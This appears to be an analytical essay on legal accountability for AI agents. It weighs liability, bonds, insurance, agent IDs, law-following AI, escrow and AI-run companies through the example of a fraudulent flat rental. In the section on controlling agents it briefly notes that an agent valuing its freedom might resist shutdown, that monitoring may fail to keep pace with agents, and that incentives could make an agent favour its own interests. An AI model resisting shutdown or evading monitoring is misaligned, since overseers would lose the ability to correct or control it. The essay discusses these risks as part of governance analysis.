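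Scholars disagree about whether an agent would want to avoid a sanction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) cites the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who argue that robots pursue whatever their makers programmed them to pursue and don't necessarily care about money. Arbel and his co-authors reply that a fine can work even if the agent doesn't fear it. Agents already change their plans when a tool is missing or a computer is slow, so they should also change them when a fine would get in the way of their goal.

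The experiments with contracts support part of this reply, since models cooperated far more when breaking an agreement cost them points. But the researchers had told the models about the penalty and instructed them to maximise their points. If an agent is instead told to collect as many deposits as possible by Friday, a fine that arrives next month won't change its plans, because its goal doesn't extend past Friday.

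Kolt adds that many failures come from incompetence rather than bad motives. Threatening the agent with punishment won't help if it wrongly believes that the flat is available, or promises to send keys it has no way to send.

### Making the principal or provider pay

The stranger can meet all four conditions even though his agent can't. He also chose the agent, wrote its instructions and can switch it off, so making him pay gives him a reason to do these things carefully.

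He can't simply manage the agent like an employee, however. Kolt examines this problem through agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as estate agents and company directors. These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, because in US law an agent has to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. Kolt finds that each of the three usual ways to control an agent works badly on software:

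- **Incentives.** A commission works on an estate agent who wants money. A developer could try to make an AI agent want money too, but then it would have a reason to put its own interests before its principal's. Preventing that conflict is one of the main purposes of agency law.
- **Monitoring.** An AI agent may act too fast and too often for a person to follow, and checking every step defeats the purpose of delegating the work. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they have similar weaknesses. Monitoring also only identifies a problem, and somebody still has to act on it.
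- **Enforcement.** A principal can dismiss a human agent, and a court or regulator can impose a fine or withdraw a licence. Switching off an AI agent may be costly if a business depends on it. Fines and a bad name mean nothing to an agent that values neither money nor reputation, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

Kolt therefore favours liability for the people and companies behind the agent but warns against copying agency law too closely. A principal's liability often depends on how much control he had, so the stranger could protect himself by leaving his agent unsupervised. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The stranger could have checked that the flat existed. The company that provides the agent might have noticed a series of complaints about him.

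Kolt thinks US agency law also offers a better model. It makes principals liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent, so leaving the agent alone is no defence. But this liability covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Liability works badly when the principal is untraceable or has no money. Suppose the stranger's agent takes 24,000 euros in deposits from 40 families. The stranger moves the money out of reach and has another 10,000 euros that a court could seize. If there is a 50% chance that anyone finds him, he can expect to lose 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 euros. A larger fine makes no difference, because a court can't seize more than the 10,000 euros. And since each family has lost only 900 euros, it may not be worth suing him in another country.

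The provider is easier to find than the stranger and more likely to have money. If it had to pay when a customer disappeared, it would have a reason to check who its customers are. But it would probably also charge honest customers more, and it may have had no way of knowing that the flat didn't exist. If the stranger downloaded an open-weight model and runs it himself, there may be no provider to sue.

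Arbel and his co-authors make a more general objection. If a shop employee attacks a customer, a court can punish the employee as well as the shop, which matters because the shop often couldn't have prevented the attack. They expect the same problem with AI agents, because a principal may be careful and solvent but still unable to foresee what its agent will do. This argument supports sanctioning the agent only if such sanctions would work.

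### Attaching money and a name to the agent

A *bond* is money that someone deposits with a third party before the agent starts work, and that customers can claim if the agent breaks its promise. The depositor can't protect the money by deleting or renaming the agent, so a bond works even if the agent has no lasting identity. The threat of losing the money still acts on the depositor, not on the agent.

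The stranger could fund the bond himself, or the provider could do it for him. He could also pay a fee to a surety, a company that compensates the customer and then recovers the money from him. A surety would want to know who he is and whether he can repay it, so the requirement would exclude many fraudsters. Honest landlords would probably pass the fee on to their customers.

The bond also has to keep pace with the agent's business. A 5,000-euro bond seems generous compared with one 600-euro deposit. But if the agent has taken 40 deposits, the stranger gains 24,000 euros by disappearing and loses only 5,000. If *n* customers have each paid a deposit *D*, and a default costs him the whole bond *B* with probability *q*, the bond deters him only if

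*qB* > *nD*.

With *q* = 0.8, *B* has to be more than 30,000 euros. An agent can take 40 bookings in a minute, so each new customer would need an up-to-date record of how many others already depend on the same bond.

An arbitrator, a marketplace or a court also has to decide whether the agent broke its promise, because a program can't check whether the keys opened the door. An arbitrator the stranger chooses and pays may favour him, and a family could falsely claim that it never got the keys.

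Liability insurers generally pay for accidents and exclude harm that the insured person caused on purpose. A policy might pay if the agent rented out a flat by mistake when another customer had already booked it, but probably not if the person the agent was acting for never had a flat.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, for companies sued because an AI tool had performed worse than expected. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies from January 2026. A business that runs agents may therefore need separate cover. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers estimate its reliability. These measures don't help a person harmed by an agent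 if its operator is uninsured.

The family can claim on a bond or policy more easily if it can prove which agent it dealt with. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent an *agent ID*, a unique identifier protected by cryptography against imitation. The ID could link to a verified person or company and to certificates about the agent. It could also connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates, so the stranger couldn't have one copy take the money and then blame another for not sending the keys. To protect privacy, a trusted intermediary could hold the stranger's name and reveal it only in a dispute.

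In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk at an AI alignment workshop, Chan describes such IDs as an audit trail that leads to the person behind the agent. Websites could use their existing anti-bot software to block any agent without a valid ID. But Chan regards enforcement as an open question, and a website that earns money from every booking has some reason not to require IDs.

IDs and certificates can also create false confidence. Someone may steal an ID, and a certifier may not check anything. Chan and colleagues cite the privacy seals that the company TRUSTe issued to websites. In a 2009 study, Edelman found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Untrustworthy sites may have had the most to gain from a seal. A certificate is probably more useful if it covers only facts that someone can check, such as the size of the agent's bond.

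### Agents that comply without a threat

If threats don't work on the agent, its developer can try to make it comply without them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions, even ones that would benefit the principal.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains how this proposal builds on agency law, which assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law. A human letting agent who knowingly takes deposits for an imaginary flat can go to prison, so many would refuse, and a fraudster has to find one who is willing. An AI agent that obeys every instruction would remove that difficulty. A law-following AI agent would refuse to take the deposits, which protects renters even if nobody can find the fraudster or seize his money afterwards.

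*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes two difficulties in applying laws to AI agents. Many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. Taking a deposit on a flat is generally fraud if the person taking it never means to provide the flat, but it isn't clear what an AI agent "means" to do. Other laws don't cover actions that are harmless when one person does them but harmful when millions of agents do. According to the paper, solving these problems will likely take technical work and may also take new laws.

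An agent can obey the law and still leave the family without the flat. If it honestly believes that the flat is available, taking the deposit is usually not a crime, even if it later breaches the contract by failing to deliver. Training makes good behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The stranger also chooses the agent, so if some models refuse to commit fraud, he can look for one that doesn't refuse.

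These weaknesses are a reason to enforce the agreement outside the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that even if the law recognised agents as persons, a legal duty wouldn't give an agent any reason to avoid breaking it. Compensation also can't undo every harm. They therefore want to prevent breaches regardless of the agent's goals. Under one of their Proof-Carrying Contracts, the family would get its 600 euros back from escrow unless the agent proved by the deadline that it had delivered the keys.

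The stranger has to agree to such a contract, and a fraudster won't, but his refusal warns the family before they pay. Even if he did agree, the contract would only protect their money and couldn't provide them with a flat.

### Companies run by agents

Another way to make threats work is to give agents something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* summarises their case as a game-theoretic argument that these rights would help deter harmful behaviour. An agent that owns property and profits from trade risks losing both if it cheats.

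Agents may not need new rights for this. Shawn Bayern, a US law professor, argued in 2015 that American company law already lets software control a company. A person founds a limited liability company, signs an agreement that obliges it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves it with no human members. The company can still own property and make contracts. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, objected in 2018 that companies run by algorithms would be useful mostly for crime and should be banned.

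Arbel and his co-authors propose a version that keeps humans involved. Their "A-corp" is a company run by AI agents and owned by people listed in a public register. It can own property, make contracts and be sued. Whoever creates the A-corp gives one AI manager a secret digital key, and the manager can issue limited permissions to other agents. If the stranger rented out his flat through an A-corp, one copy of the agent might have permission to answer questions and another to accept deposits of up to 600 euros.

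Any action that carries a valid permission would legally count as the A-corp's own. The A-corp couldn't blame a rogue copy, because no individual copy would have a legal identity. It would continue to exist when sessions end or its owner switches to a different model. It would therefore meet two of the conditions for deterrence, because it would have a lasting identity and could have assets to lose.

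The other two conditions depend on how the agents behave. Arbel and his co-authors expect the manager to protect the company's money because, whatever its goals, it needs money to pay for computing time. It should therefore give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals, since others might spend the money on something else. Managers that choose badly will bankrupt their companies, and the A-corps that survive should behave like single agents that weigh the cost of a fine.

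This is a prediction about how such a market would develop, and nobody has tested it with real A-corps. Bankruptcy also removes bad companies only after they have failed, often leaving customers unpaid. It favours profitable companies, which may not be honest. If courts rarely catch fraud, an A-corp that takes deposits for flats that don't exist might outlast its honest competitors.

Many critics are more worried about the people behind the agent. Kolt traces this concern to at least 1996, when Curtis Karnow warned of the temptation to treat intelligent software as a separate legal entity and so absolve the humans involved. Similarly, under ancient Roman law, an owner could give a slave a fund to trade with, the *peculium*, and was liable only up to its value. The stranger could put 100 euros into an A-corp, take 24,000 euros in deposits, pay the money to himself and let the company go bankrupt.

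Arbel and his co-authors nevertheless want owners to have limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They reply that courts already make owners pay personally in cases like this one, where someone uses a company to hide a fraud or gives it too little money for its business. Registration fees and capital requirements would also make it expensive to keep founding new companies. If this proved too weak, legislators could make owners liable for everything. The reply is convincing when a court can reach the owner. But if the stranger registered under someone else's name or lives abroad, the families are hardly better off.

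An A-corp is a legal fiction, like any company, so a court could dissolve it without deciding whether AI systems have moral rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a carmaker can recall a defective model, but a recall of AI systems that were themselves recognised as persons would have to respect their rights. It suggests that pausing a system might not violate a right to continued existence. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that under any proposal worth considering, humans keep the right to have their states protect them from harm by AI.

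### Who pays for the missing keys

The table applies these proposals to the family's two losses (the 600-euro deposit and the extra 300 euros for the hotel) and to people who might later book with the same stranger.

| Arrangement | Deposit (600 euros) | Extra hotel cost (300 euros) | Later customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the stranger | Covered if the family finds him and he has money | Usually covered on the same conditions | Safer if he expects to get caught |
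| Claim against the provider | Covered if the law makes the provider liable | Covered on the same condition | Safer if the provider bans him |
| Bond | Covered up to the family's share of the bond | Covered only if the terms include it | Safer if the bond exceeds his gain |
| Liability insurance | Perhaps covered after an honest mistake, but not after fraud | Same | Little change |
| Agent ID | Not covered, but the family learns whom to sue | Same | Can avoid him until he gets a new ID |
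| Law-following agent | Never paid, if the agent knows there is no flat | Avoided if the family then books elsewhere in time | Same protection |
| Escrow until delivery | Returned at the deadline | Not covered | Same protection for their deposits |
| A-corp | Covered up to what the company owns, or more if a court makes the owner pay | Same | Safer if its managers respond to fines |

Escrow protects the deposit most reliably, because it works even if the stranger has vanished, has no money and never intended to provide a flat. The hotel cost has to come from other money, such as a bond. Combining escrow with a bond makes the bond much cheaper. If all 40 deposits are in escrow, the stranger gains nothing by disappearing, so the bond only has to cover the customers' extra costs. It can then be 40 × 300 = 12,000 euros, instead of the more than 30,000 needed without escrow.

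This protection also burdens honest landlords. A landlord who needs the deposits to rent the flats from their owners has to provide the bond and find up to 24,000 euros elsewhere until the keys arrive. A large letting company can probably borrow that money easily, but someone with one flat and no credit history might not be able to, even if he has never let a customer down.
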